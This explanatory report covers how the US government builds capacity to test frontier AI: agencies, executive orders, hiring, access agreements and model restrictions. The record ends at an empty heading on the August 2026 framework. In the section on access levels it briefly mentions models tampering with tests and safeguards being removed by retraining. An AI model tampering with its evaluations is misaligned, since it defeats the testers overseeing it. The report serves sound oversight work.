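# How the US government builds the capacity to evaluate frontier AI, and whether it changes policy

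## What the government needs to know about frontier AI, and which bodies try to find out

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models and know far more about them than the officials who must make decisions about them. Since 2023 the US government has tried to narrow this gap by developing technical capacity, meaning the people, access, equipment and authority it needs to judge AI systems for itself. Its main civilian testing body is a small Commerce Department centre that has had three names in three years. The National Security Agency, the Energy Department's laboratories and several other bodies do parts of the same work.

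Companies know more about their models than the government does, beginning in development. A company's engineers know what data went into a model, how it scored on internal tests, how it behaved before they added safeguards and, once it is on sale, what customers do with it. They also work with models that nobody outside the company has seen. Officials see the product and what the company publishes about it, usually a report for which the company chose the tests, ran them and decided what to include. Even an honest report can lack information that officials need. For example, a company can test whether its model finds flaws in common software, but it cannot easily learn how the model would perform against a classified military network.

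In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press compares AI with the car industry. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies in the seats, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. AI companies have shared details of their models by voluntary agreement since the Biden administration. In September 2026 President Donald Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. Self-policing if anything increases the need for public expertise, because officials who cannot examine a model will have trouble telling whether its maker has kept its promises. The comparison with cars is limited because two cars of the same make will crash in much the same way, whereas a model does thousands of different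 tasks, its results depend on the instructions and tools that testers give it, and its maker can change it overnight.

A government may want this knowledge without wanting to regulate. Trump's June 2026 Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up classified testing of models' hacking ability. In it he rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and in the next paragraph wrote that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". An administration that leaves the companies alone still has to protect its own networks. Some of the companies also want the government to be better at testing. According to ABC News, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the Commerce centre more money and support. It may have its own reasons, since customers would trust a good result from a government laboratory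 more than the company's word.

### The four parts of technical capacity

A model stops being "frontier" when better ones arrive, although its abilities, and any danger they pose, stay the same. EO 14409 uses a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", which is a model that the director of the National Security Agency finds to pass a classified threshold of hacking ability. A model that leads the world in biology could therefore fall outside the order.

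An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, with a stated task set and scoring rule. For example, a tester might give a model fifty programs with known security holes, let it work on each for an hour and count the holes it exploits. This definition is stricter than everyday usage, and it excludes an expert's impressions from an afternoon of talking to a model. An expert who comes away alarmed may well be right, but nobody else can repeat the conversation and compare results.

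How a government gets access to a model depends on how the company distributes it. Many leading models run only on computers that the developer controls or rents, so users send in requests and receive answers. A company that releases an open-weight model gives away the model's files, including its weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model. Officials can test it without anyone's permission, but they cannot recall it if testing reveals a problem.

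Technical capacity has four parts: people, access, measurement and authority to act on results. The people are staff who can run a test and know when to distrust it. Access means being able to use the version of a model that the question requires, which may be unreleased or have its safeguards removed. Measurement includes the tests, the computers that run them and the methods for turning a score into a finding. Authority is the right to act on that finding, or at least to bring it to an official who can.

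Each part is of limited use alone. Skilled staff without access can examine only what any customer can buy. If they have access but no sound tests, they collect anecdotes. A minister or agency head who has full legal powers but none of the other parts ends up relying on a company's account of its own product, which technical capacity is supposed to prevent.

Authority is probably the weakest of the four in the United States. Trump wrote into EO 14409 that its section on frontier models authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A federal tester who finds something alarming in an unreleased model can tell the company and other officials. Any further action depends on powers that agencies hold for other purposes, such as buying software, controlling exports or ordering federal departments to repair their networks.

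### Which body does what

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It writes standards and guidelines, most of them voluntary, and has little power to compel anyone. *Super intelligence* (2017), a NIST overview page revised in September 2026, lists the agency's AI work as research and development, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and the application of best practices.

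CAISI, a centre within NIST, tests frontier models before and after release and does related research, all under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI has also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), receives, and by November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported.

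The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. It intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so its staff know how to break into systems and how to defend them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. In EO 14409, Trump directed the NSA's director to decide which models count as covered. He told CISA to issue cyber defence directives to civilian agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and volunteers from industry to find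 software flaws and coordinate repairs.

The Energy Department's national laboratories have supercomputers, scientific data and scientists, some of whom work on nuclear weapons. A specialist with a security clearance can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct, which a civilian software tester usually cannot. However, the laboratories' largest AI programme, the Genesis Mission, is meant to speed up scientific discovery, not to evaluate commercial models. Trump launched it in November 2025 to combine the laboratories' resources in one research system, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

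Testers can measure a Chinese model once its developer has put it online, but not one the company is still training, and they cannot count the chips in its data centres. Finding out what foreign developers have not released is the job of the intelligence community, the US agencies that collect and analyse secret information under the coordination of the Director of National Intelligence.

Congress has three support agencies. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes background reports, the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes and assesses technologies, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost. None of them runs a laboratory to test frontier models, so legislators depend on the executive branch, the companies and outside researchers for test results.

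Responsibility is not clearly divided among the executive agencies. CAISI has the standing agreements with developers, and its remit covers several kinds of risk. The NSA has the classified knowledge and, since June 2026, responsibility for the formal decision about one kind of risk, hacking. The part of EO 14409 on frontier models requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department, among other bodies, through the director of NIST, but the text does not mention CAISI.

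### From the AI Safety Institute to the Super Intelligence Force

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which Axios traces to an executive order President Joe Biden issued that year. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre went on testing models, so the general expectation that it would turn from safety to speeding up American AI was at most half right, even though the new name dropped the word "safety".

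The AI Action Plan of July 2025 helps to explain why. It gave CAISI several evaluation tasks, although the administration presents the plan mainly as deregulation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on EO 14409 describes it as a call to examine and remove onerous rules. Under the plan, CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, drawing on other agencies' knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It was also to compare American systems with those of rival countries, look for hidden weaknesses in the foreign ones, study how far Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions, and help other agencies learn to run evaluations. These tasks had some practical effect, since the Commerce Department said that the renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI reflected the plan.

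EO 14409 followed on 2 June 2026 and brought the security agencies into model testing. On 29 September Trump signed EO 14434, which makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). NASA is rewording its communications to comply, according to *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), an explainer the agency updated in November 2026. On its *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* site, the White House now calls the Genesis Mission, which began as an "artificial intelligence" project, the nation's flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative.

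The change can mislead readers who know the older meaning of "superintelligence". Researchers have long used the word for a hypothetical system that far exceeds humans at nearly everything, but since September 2026 the federal government has used it for AI of any kind, including spam filters. The law itself has not changed. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the order applies the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence to the new term, and that it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to send Congress wording for an updated definition.

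On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the Force's work as coordination and as outreach to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators, AI companies and others. It does not list testing models, and none of the four members comes from the Commerce Department, where the civilian testers work.

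By 12 October the testing centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) uses this name and reports a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The text below uses the older, more familiar abbreviation, CAISI, for the centre in every period.

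### The decisions that such knowledge could inform

The first decision is when to release a model, which is up to the company. Under present rules, officials can only try to persuade it. If evaluators find that the model can break into well-defended systems, the company might delay release, add safeguards or give operators of critical infrastructure early access. The finding is useful only if it arrives within weeks.

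Government agencies buy AI systems in large numbers for their own use, and they can refuse a product that leaks data or fails at the task. In July 2025 Trump also barred them from using models with what the White House called "ideological biases or social agendas". Agencies can apply that rule consistently only if there is an agreed way to measure bias in a model's answers.

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, in part to slow Chinese work on frontier models. To judge whether the controls work, officials need to estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones and find out what hardware the Chinese developers used. Testing a published model can help them estimate the gap, but identifying the hardware may require intelligence gathering.

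To defend against attacks, network operators need specific information early. If testers can say which kinds of flaw a new model finds, and not only that it is good at hacking, operators can repair those flaws before criminals have the same tool. The White House had this use in mind when it ordered the clearinghouse for software flaws.

Legislation moves more slowly, and legislators need facts that will still hold when the law takes effect. They have to choose which models a law covers, and criteria based on computing power, company revenue or measured ability would each cover a different set. An ability threshold comes closest to what most legislators worry about, but unlike the other two, nobody can enforce it without a body able to measure what models can do.

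## Hiring and training officials who understand frontier AI

The government needs people with three levels of knowledge about AI. Most officials need general literacy, meaning a rough idea of what current models can do, how they go wrong and when to call a specialist. Officials who buy AI systems or oversee their use need enough working knowledge to write a test into a contract and to notice when a supplier's evidence doesn't support its claims. The few who test frontier models need the research skill to design an evaluation, run it and work out whether a surprising score reflects the model's ability or a bug in the test.

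Short courses can spread AI literacy, and a course combined with practice on real purchases can build working knowledge. Research skill takes years to acquire, so the government has to hire people who already have it or borrow them from universities, laboratories and companies.

### Training for literacy and working knowledge

Congress passed the *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act*, usually called the AI Training Act, in 2022. It requires the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, to provide AI training at least once a year. The training is for staff who manage programmes, buy goods and services, estimate costs, run logistics, or develop and test systems, and agency heads can add others. It must cover how AI works, its benefits and risks, ways to reduce the risks, and likely trends. Congress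 excluded the Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains nuclear weapons, and the law expires in October 2032. Nobody is required to attend the training, and the law requires an update only every two years, which is slow for a course that covers frontier models.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and buildings for other agencies, ran the 2024 series with the budget office. According to GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024), more than 14,000 people from nearly 200 government organisations registered for 21 sessions and gave them an average satisfaction rating of 92%. Academics from Stanford, Princeton and George Washington University designed and taught three tracks: purchasing, leadership and policy, and technical matters. GSA told applicants that no session required technical expertise, even in the technical track.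 The series therefore mainly taught AI literacy, with some working knowledge for purchasing staff.

Other courses serve narrower groups. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on improving the federal government, trains senior executives. Its *Expanding leadership training in AI* (2024) reports that the nonprofit enrolled 140 executives from almost 30 agencies in autumn 2024, and more than 550 government leaders since 2019. For purchasing staff, the Federal Acquisition Institute has a 28-hour online credential in prompt engineering, the skill of wording requests to a model. The institute recommends it for getting more out of tools such as ChatGPT. The credential probably makes contracting officers better users of AI, but it is less likely to help them judge a supplier's test results.

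GSA published the figures that Congress asked for. The AI Training Act calls for a way to measure participation and collect feedback, but not for a measure of what people do differently afterwards. More advanced courses have the same weakness. GSA's *Mastering Agentic AI Systems* covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and expects participants to read technical material at the level of an intermediate software engineer. To earn credit for a session, participants in the cohort that started in July 2026 had to stay for 50 minutes and submit three short quizzes, but their answers didn't have to be correct.

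How agencies buy AI is a better test of training. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported that officials at all five agencies it interviewed had trouble getting access to subject-matter experts and struggled with early testing and continuous evaluation of what they bought. GAO also studied 13 purchases at four of the agencies in depth and found that none of the four systematically collected lessons from its AI contracts. Their policies did not require it. The sample was small, and GAO did not choose it to represent the whole government or set out to judge the training. But when the audit ended, more than three years after Congress passed the AI Training Act, agencies were still short of the knowledge the Act was meant to spread. Comparing the testing terms in contracts written before and after a course would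 be a better measure of its value than another satisfaction survey.

### The hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

Such courses do not produce people who can evaluate a frontier model. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a "National AI Talent Surge" to recruit specialists as part of EO 14110, the executive order to which Axios traces CAISI's origin. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force, which was in charge of the surge, reported in *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) that by the end of March 2024 agencies had hired more than 150 people directly and government-wide technology programmes had brought in another 22. The total had reached 250 by October 2024, according to Lawfare, and the task force planned to add more than 500 over the following year.

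In the month after Biden signed the order, AI job applications to the technology programmes rose by an average of 288%. However, the 250 people hired included some in "AI-enabling" roles, such as programme managers, lawyers, civil rights specialists and recruiters. They may well have been useful, but only some of the 250 could have tested a frontier model.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave agencies direct-hire authority, which lets them skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates, for AI posts in six occupations, including computer scientist and data scientist. OPM also allowed temporary appointments of up to four years outside the normal competitive system. The Department of Homeland Security used direct hire to recruit for its AI Corps, a planned group of fifty technologists. Across the government, though, only about 30% of advertisements for AI and AI-enabling jobs used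 the authority. One likely reason is that agencies typically have no recruiters or personnel offices with the capacity to concentrate on technical staff, a problem described in Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026).

Pay is a harder problem, partly because the law limits it. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force wrote that for technical roles the "government cannot match private sector compensation". OPM could remind agencies of the incentives they already had, but it needed Congress to raise the ceilings on special salary rates, on pay for posts that demand extreme expertise, and on student loan repayments. It sent Congress a proposal to do so. Technology companies also often pay partly in shares or options that employees receive over several years, and agencies have nothing similar to offer. Agencies can offer work that is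 hard to find elsewhere, such as testing a model against classified knowledge of weapons or networks. That may persuade some people to accept lower pay for a year or two, but fewer are likely to accept it for a whole career.

New staff also need tools to work with. The task force surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, and about half said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI. The sample was small, but the responses suggest that some agencies were recruiting specialists before they had the tools those specialists needed.

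GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked 13 management and hiring requirements from Biden's order and found that agencies had fully met all of them. Most were steps such as convening a council, reviewing hiring rules or issuing guidance on pay, so an agency could comply without hiring anyone. An earlier audit of civilian agencies, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that OPM had not met a legal requirement to create or update a job category for AI work. By May 2024 OPM had estimated the number of AI-related positions and forecast future numbers, but it still had no category.

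The Defense Department had the same trouble on a larger scale. GAO concluded in a separate audit, also called *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2023), that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The department promised to finish part of the work by March 2027, but as of September 2025 it had given GAO no further update. The audit examined the department as a whole, so it does not show whether the NSA, which now decides what counts as a covered model, has enough testers.

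### What the staff cuts of 2025 removed

The Trump administration cut the federal workforce before Biden's hiring drive reached its second-year target. According to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), nearly 378,000 employees left 22 large agencies during 2025 and about 127,000 joined. Total staff fell by more than 11% between December 2024 and January 2026.

Nobody can say with confidence how many AI specialists were among them, partly because OPM had no job category for them. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* found that about a quarter of the AI-specific job listings it examined dated from 2024 or later. Many of the people hired were therefore still on probation, a trial period in which agencies can dismiss staff much more easily, when the cuts began in early 2025. Bennett, writing in Time, judged that the cuts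 had undermined Trump's own AI plans, which included an April 2025 directive telling every agency to hire more people with AI experience.

The government also lost technologists who had spent years there. According to The Week's *Trump wants to build out AI with a new 'Tech Force'*, it closed 18F, a General Services Administration team of nearly 100 people that built software for other agencies, and senior technologists at the U.S. Digital Service lost their jobs. Neither group tested frontier models, but their members knew how to get technical work done inside an agency, which new recruits usually have to learn.

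The losses at NIST are less clear than early reports suggested. In February 2025 Lawfare described a plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees there and repeated a warning from Axios that it might "gut" the centre now called CAISI. A year later, APS News (2026) found no formal layoffs at NIST in OPM's data. Staff may still have left under pressure, since formal layoffs exclude dismissals during probation and voluntary resignations, and science agencies in general lost staff much faster than they hired. But the 497 dismissals were only planned, so they can't be counted as losses.

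OPM shrank while it was taking charge of the next recruitment drive. GAO (2026) found that OPM's staff fell by 35%, or 1,052 people, between December 2024 and March 2026, and that 57% of those who left had at least 11 years of federal service. OPM's office for workforce policy and innovation shrank by 45% over two fiscal years. OPM refused to meet GAO's auditors or answer their written questions, so the auditors could not find out what the agency expected to gain.

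By mid-2026 the administration was recruiting again through job sites for students, shared advertisements and technology fellowships, methods that Newhouse (2026) traced to the previous administration in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*. In August, OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a government-wide goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). The U.S. Digital Corps, a Biden-era two-year fellowship designed to lead to a permanent federal job, also survived and graduated its largest class yet in July (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

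### The US Tech Force

The administration's main new hiring route is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 technologists a year for one- or two-year terms. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research organisation Institute for Law & AI, explains that OPM recruits and assesses candidates, and individual agencies then hire, onboard and pay them. Agencies hire them under Schedule A, an exception to competitive hiring that lets agencies skip the usual ranking of applicants.

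The Tech Force grew slowly at first. Applications closed on 2 February 2026, and by May agencies had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by 17 November, half the target for the first cohort, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the programme was "going really well". Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained that onboarding took too long. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud services, wrote that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and was temporarily placed on administrative leave because of the post.

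Five hundred people in less than a year is still about twice as many as Biden's drive hired in its first year, but the hiring may have done little for frontier testing. The Tech Force's listed projects include building applications, modernising data, improving digital services and using AI, and the Institute for Law & AI had to argue that evaluating models would fit the programme too. Fellows on such projects mostly add working knowledge to the agencies that employ them. The number of researchers at CAISI depends more on its own budget and hiring powers, and a House bill would cap its "critical technical experts", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

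### Hiring time and the interval between models

An agency that starts recruiting when a worrying model appears will usually be too late to test it. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that ordinary competitive hiring takes about 100 days and a security clearance takes two to six months or more. It thinks the assessment steps under Schedule A could take only a few weeks if the agency has enough staff to run them.

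In the table's hypothetical case, an agency advertises for a tester on the day a company releases a model, and the company releases a new one every 90 days. The clearance process begins once hiring ends, hiring under Schedule A takes three weeks, and a month is 30 days.

| Hiring route | Clearance | Days until the tester starts | Newer models already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, 100 days | 60 days | 160 | 1 |
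| Competitive, 100 days | 180 days | 280 | 3 |
| Schedule A, 21 days | 60 days | 81 | 0 |
| Schedule A, 21 days | 180 days | 201 | 2 |

If the clearance is slow, a tester hired through even the fastest route arrives two model releases late. The total wait is shorter if hiring and clearance overlap, and someone who handles only unclassified material may not need a clearance at all. But the hacking tests under EO 14409 are classified, so the people who work on them will need one. Agencies can also grant interim clearances, which let people start before the final decision and can save months, though the institute found that agencies seem to use them unevenly. The Tech Force's record suggests that the table's Schedule A figures are optimistic, since only 10 people had started three months after applications closed.

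Delays in bringing in experts matter most in an emergency. Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) warns that the government has too few AI security specialists to respond to a national security crisis and no way to bring in outside experts within days. Keeping a permanent team and giving a reserve of outside experts security clearances in advance would be safer. Both cost money even in years without a crisis, when they are easy to cut.

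### Borrowed experts and conflicts of interest

Agencies can borrow experts faster than they can build a permanent team. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets them take on staff temporarily from universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force called such appointments "excellent, but underutilized" and suggested that agencies expand their use and funding. In February 2024, OPM published an inventory of federal rotation programmes, with advice on using them to gain AI expertise. GAO closed two recommendations as a result, although the inventory does not itself place anyone in an agency. The Energy Department's laboratories were also helping to train students through internships, as part of a pilot with the National Science Foundation that aimed to train 500 researchers by 2025.

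Fellowships bring people into government for a fixed term. The Presidential Innovation Fellows, for example, are senior technologists who spend a year advising an agency. The task force also wanted companies, philanthropists and foundations to support fellowships that lead into government careers. Outside funding avoids the pay ceiling, but it gives the funder some influence over who enters government and which subjects they work on. An agency can limit that influence by choosing and supervising the fellows itself and disclosing who pays them.

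Short terms cause problems even when nobody has a conflict of interest. A fellow with a one-year term may spend months waiting for a clearance and learning how the agency works, then leave with that knowledge. Signs of high turnover include an agency having to rebuild its tests for each new group, or having nobody who can explain why last year's scores differ from this year's. The Institute for Law & AI suggests letting Tech Force fellows who finish their term apply for permanent posts without competing against the general public, which would at least keep some of those who want to stay.

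The objection to secondments from industry is more serious. By June 2026 the Tech Force had 37 partner companies, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. They include OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, whose models CAISI tests under voluntary agreements. OPM said when announcing the latest group that partners can nominate employees for temporary government service and help create paths into the private sector for fellows who finish. If an engineer on leave from a developer joined a testing team, they might judge their employer's next model or see a rival's before release. They would also know that they might need a job from one of these companies within two years. Even an honest tester might trust a familiar safeguard too readily or hesitate to press a doubtful finding.

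Federal rules cover some conflicts of interest. Employees may not take outside pay for their government work or use their position for financial gain, and Tech Force fellows from partner companies must take unpaid leave or resign from their old jobs. Shares are harder to deal with. The programme expects fellows to keep share packages they have not yet received in full, subject to case-by-case review, so a fellow could gain financially from an employer's success while working for the government. The Institute for Law & AI also worries that unclear rules may put off the experienced managers the programme most wants, because they have the most shares at stake.

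Defenders of secondments can reply that many of the people able to test a frontier model work at companies that build them. If the government refuses to employ them, it may have to rely on the companies' own tests, where the conflict of interest is greater. This is a good reason to borrow them, but a weaker reason to let them judge results. The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to keep an employee away from matters that affect their old employer. This works well enough when a fellow from a cloud company is modernising a benefits system. But there are so few frontier developers that a bad result for one may help all the others, and a fellow who had to avoid every such case would have little left to test. Seconded engineers could still build test software and teach permanent staff how models behave, while employees with no stake in the companies choose the tests and sign the findings.

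Exchanges can also send government employees to industry. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a proposed fellowship that would send intelligence employees to technology companies and then back to their home agencies. Fellows would learn how developers work while the government remained their long-term employer. The risk is that the host company offers them a better-paid job before they return.

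## Getting access to companies' models

Even a tester with a security clearance and no stake in the industry can examine only the models that a company lets them use. No federal law requires developers to show the government a model before release. Since 2024, officials have relied on agreements with individual developers. In June 2026, Trump issued EO 14409, which directed officials to design a separate voluntary procedure. They had finished it by early August, but the White House keeps the detailed rules secret.

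### What each level of access lets a tester learn

| Level of access | What a tester can learn | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What customers can get the product to do | Unreleased models, and abilities that safeguards block |
| Early interface | The same, some days or weeks before release | Blocked abilities, and changes the company makes after the test |
| Version with reduced safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | How the company trained the model and what its own tests found |
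| Internal documents and logs | Training methods, internal test results and behaviour in daily use | Anything the company didn't record or chose not to share |
| The model's files | How the model behaves after retraining or on a sealed network | The training history, unless the company adds documents |

The public interface is the cheapest to use, and testers don't need the company's help. After launch, they can also use it to check that the product on sale behaves like the version the company submitted. An early interface works the same way, and its main benefit is giving people more time to prepare. If testers find that a model is good at attacking a common type of server, the people who run those servers can start repairs before customers have the model.

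Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters to block them, so a low score may mean either that a model can't do a task or that its safeguards stopped it. If testers ask a model for 200 working attack programs with its safeguards on, it might refuse 190 requests and succeed at 6 of the other 10, a score of 3%. With the safeguards off, it might try all 200 and succeed at 120, or 60%. The lower figure suggests what an unskilled attacker could get from the product, and the higher one suggests what someone could get after stealing the model or finding a way around its safeguards. Officials need both figures, and if a company keeps a model on its own computers, only the company can supply a version without safeguards.

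Some questions are hard to settle by prompting a model, however much time testers have. A high score on a hacking test is weak evidence of skill if the model saw the answers during training, and the best way to check that is to search the training records. Logs of the model's work inside the company may also show rare behaviour, such as tampering with a test, that a two-week evaluation would probably miss.

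Testers who hold a model's files can run it on their own machines, and can retrain it to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. Control over where the model runs matters for classified work because a question about a particular military network may itself be secret, and a question typed into a company's ordinary interface goes to the company's computers. To avoid this, the government can move the files to its own facility, or the company can run a copy in a secure one. Both options need expensive hardware, and the files are a target for theft. Even without the files, the information gathered under EO 14409 could include sensitive model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems, which may attract attackers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

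### The agreements with five developers

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements gave NIST "access to major new models" from each company before and after public release. The wording that the Congressional Research Service quotes does not specify who decides which models are major, so a company that releases a dozen versions a year could reasonably submit only two or three.

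The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers under the current agreements "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so CAISI often gets much more than early access to an interface. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and regularly send comments through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government that CAISI convenes. A weapons scientist at an Energy Department laboratory could therefore help evaluate a model without the laboratory negotiating its own agreement. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, although NIST does not say whether companies hand over model files or run the models themselves.

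By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. If it did them all after August 2024, it averaged about two a month, a respectable rate for a centre with $10 million a year. NIST did not break the total down by company, by length or by whether the testing took place before release, so it is hard to interpret, and a check that took an afternoon may count the same as a two-month study.

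The announcement omits most of the terms that would show how strong CAISI's position is. It gives no minimum notice before a release, no number of testing days and no list of model versions that a company must supply. It also leaves out whether a company can stop CAISI from publishing a result and what happens if a company ends its agreement. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Those agreements covered only two of the frontier developers, and the 2026 round brought the number to five, not including Meta.

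### EO 14409 step by step

The agreements cover several kinds of risk. EO 14409 adds a separate procedure that covers only models' hacking ability. Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to design it. He assigned the work to the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA). They had to consult the president's science adviser, the Commerce Department (through NIST) and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity.

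These officials first had to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a standard set of tests of what a model can do in cyber operations, and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting others in the Defense Department, the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA's director. The order doesn't make clear whether this means setting the threshold, deciding whether a given model reaches it, or both. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls it a "significant institutional choice" to let an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI.

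Under the voluntary framework, a company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the definition. To answer, officials would normally need access to the model so they could run the benchmark on it. But the order's access provision applies to models that are already covered. Trump left it to the framework to set what a company must provide for the initial test, and for how long.

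If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order counts the 30 days back from that planned release, but press accounts often count them back from the public release, as the Associated Press did in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). For example, if a company plans to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. If the company releases the model straight to the public, the order gives no date to count from.

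The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a company that handed over a model two days before its partners got it would still comply with the wording. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days before public release. Industry representatives objected that such a long review would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

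The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so a power company or a maker of security software would be an obvious candidate. Trump set no criteria for choosing partners and did not say how long this stage lasts. He did make the government's own access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

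CAISI's part in this is less clear. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations of security risks, including cybersecurity. The order's benchmark is classified, so the two bodies may both test the same model for hacking ability. Reuters reported in October that CAISI has a role in the framework, and that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the plan to move its leaders. Trump provided no new money for the procedure, so the agencies have to pay for it from existing budgets.

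### Reviews before the rules were ready

The administration began restricting models before its officials had finished designing the framework. In June 2026, days after unveiling two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took them offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which the company had presented as the safer version, remained offline.

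On the same day, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI did so even though it had judged that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. O'Brien reported that OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

Both releases resemble the trusted-partner stage in EO 14409, but Anthropic's case had a different legal basis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had imposed export controls on the company. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described this as effectively creating a licensing regime that could spread to other developers. EO 14409's disclaimer of compulsory licensing did not prevent the controls, because they rest on a separate power. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary framework had to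 consider that the government could still restrict its model through export controls.

### The framework of August 2026

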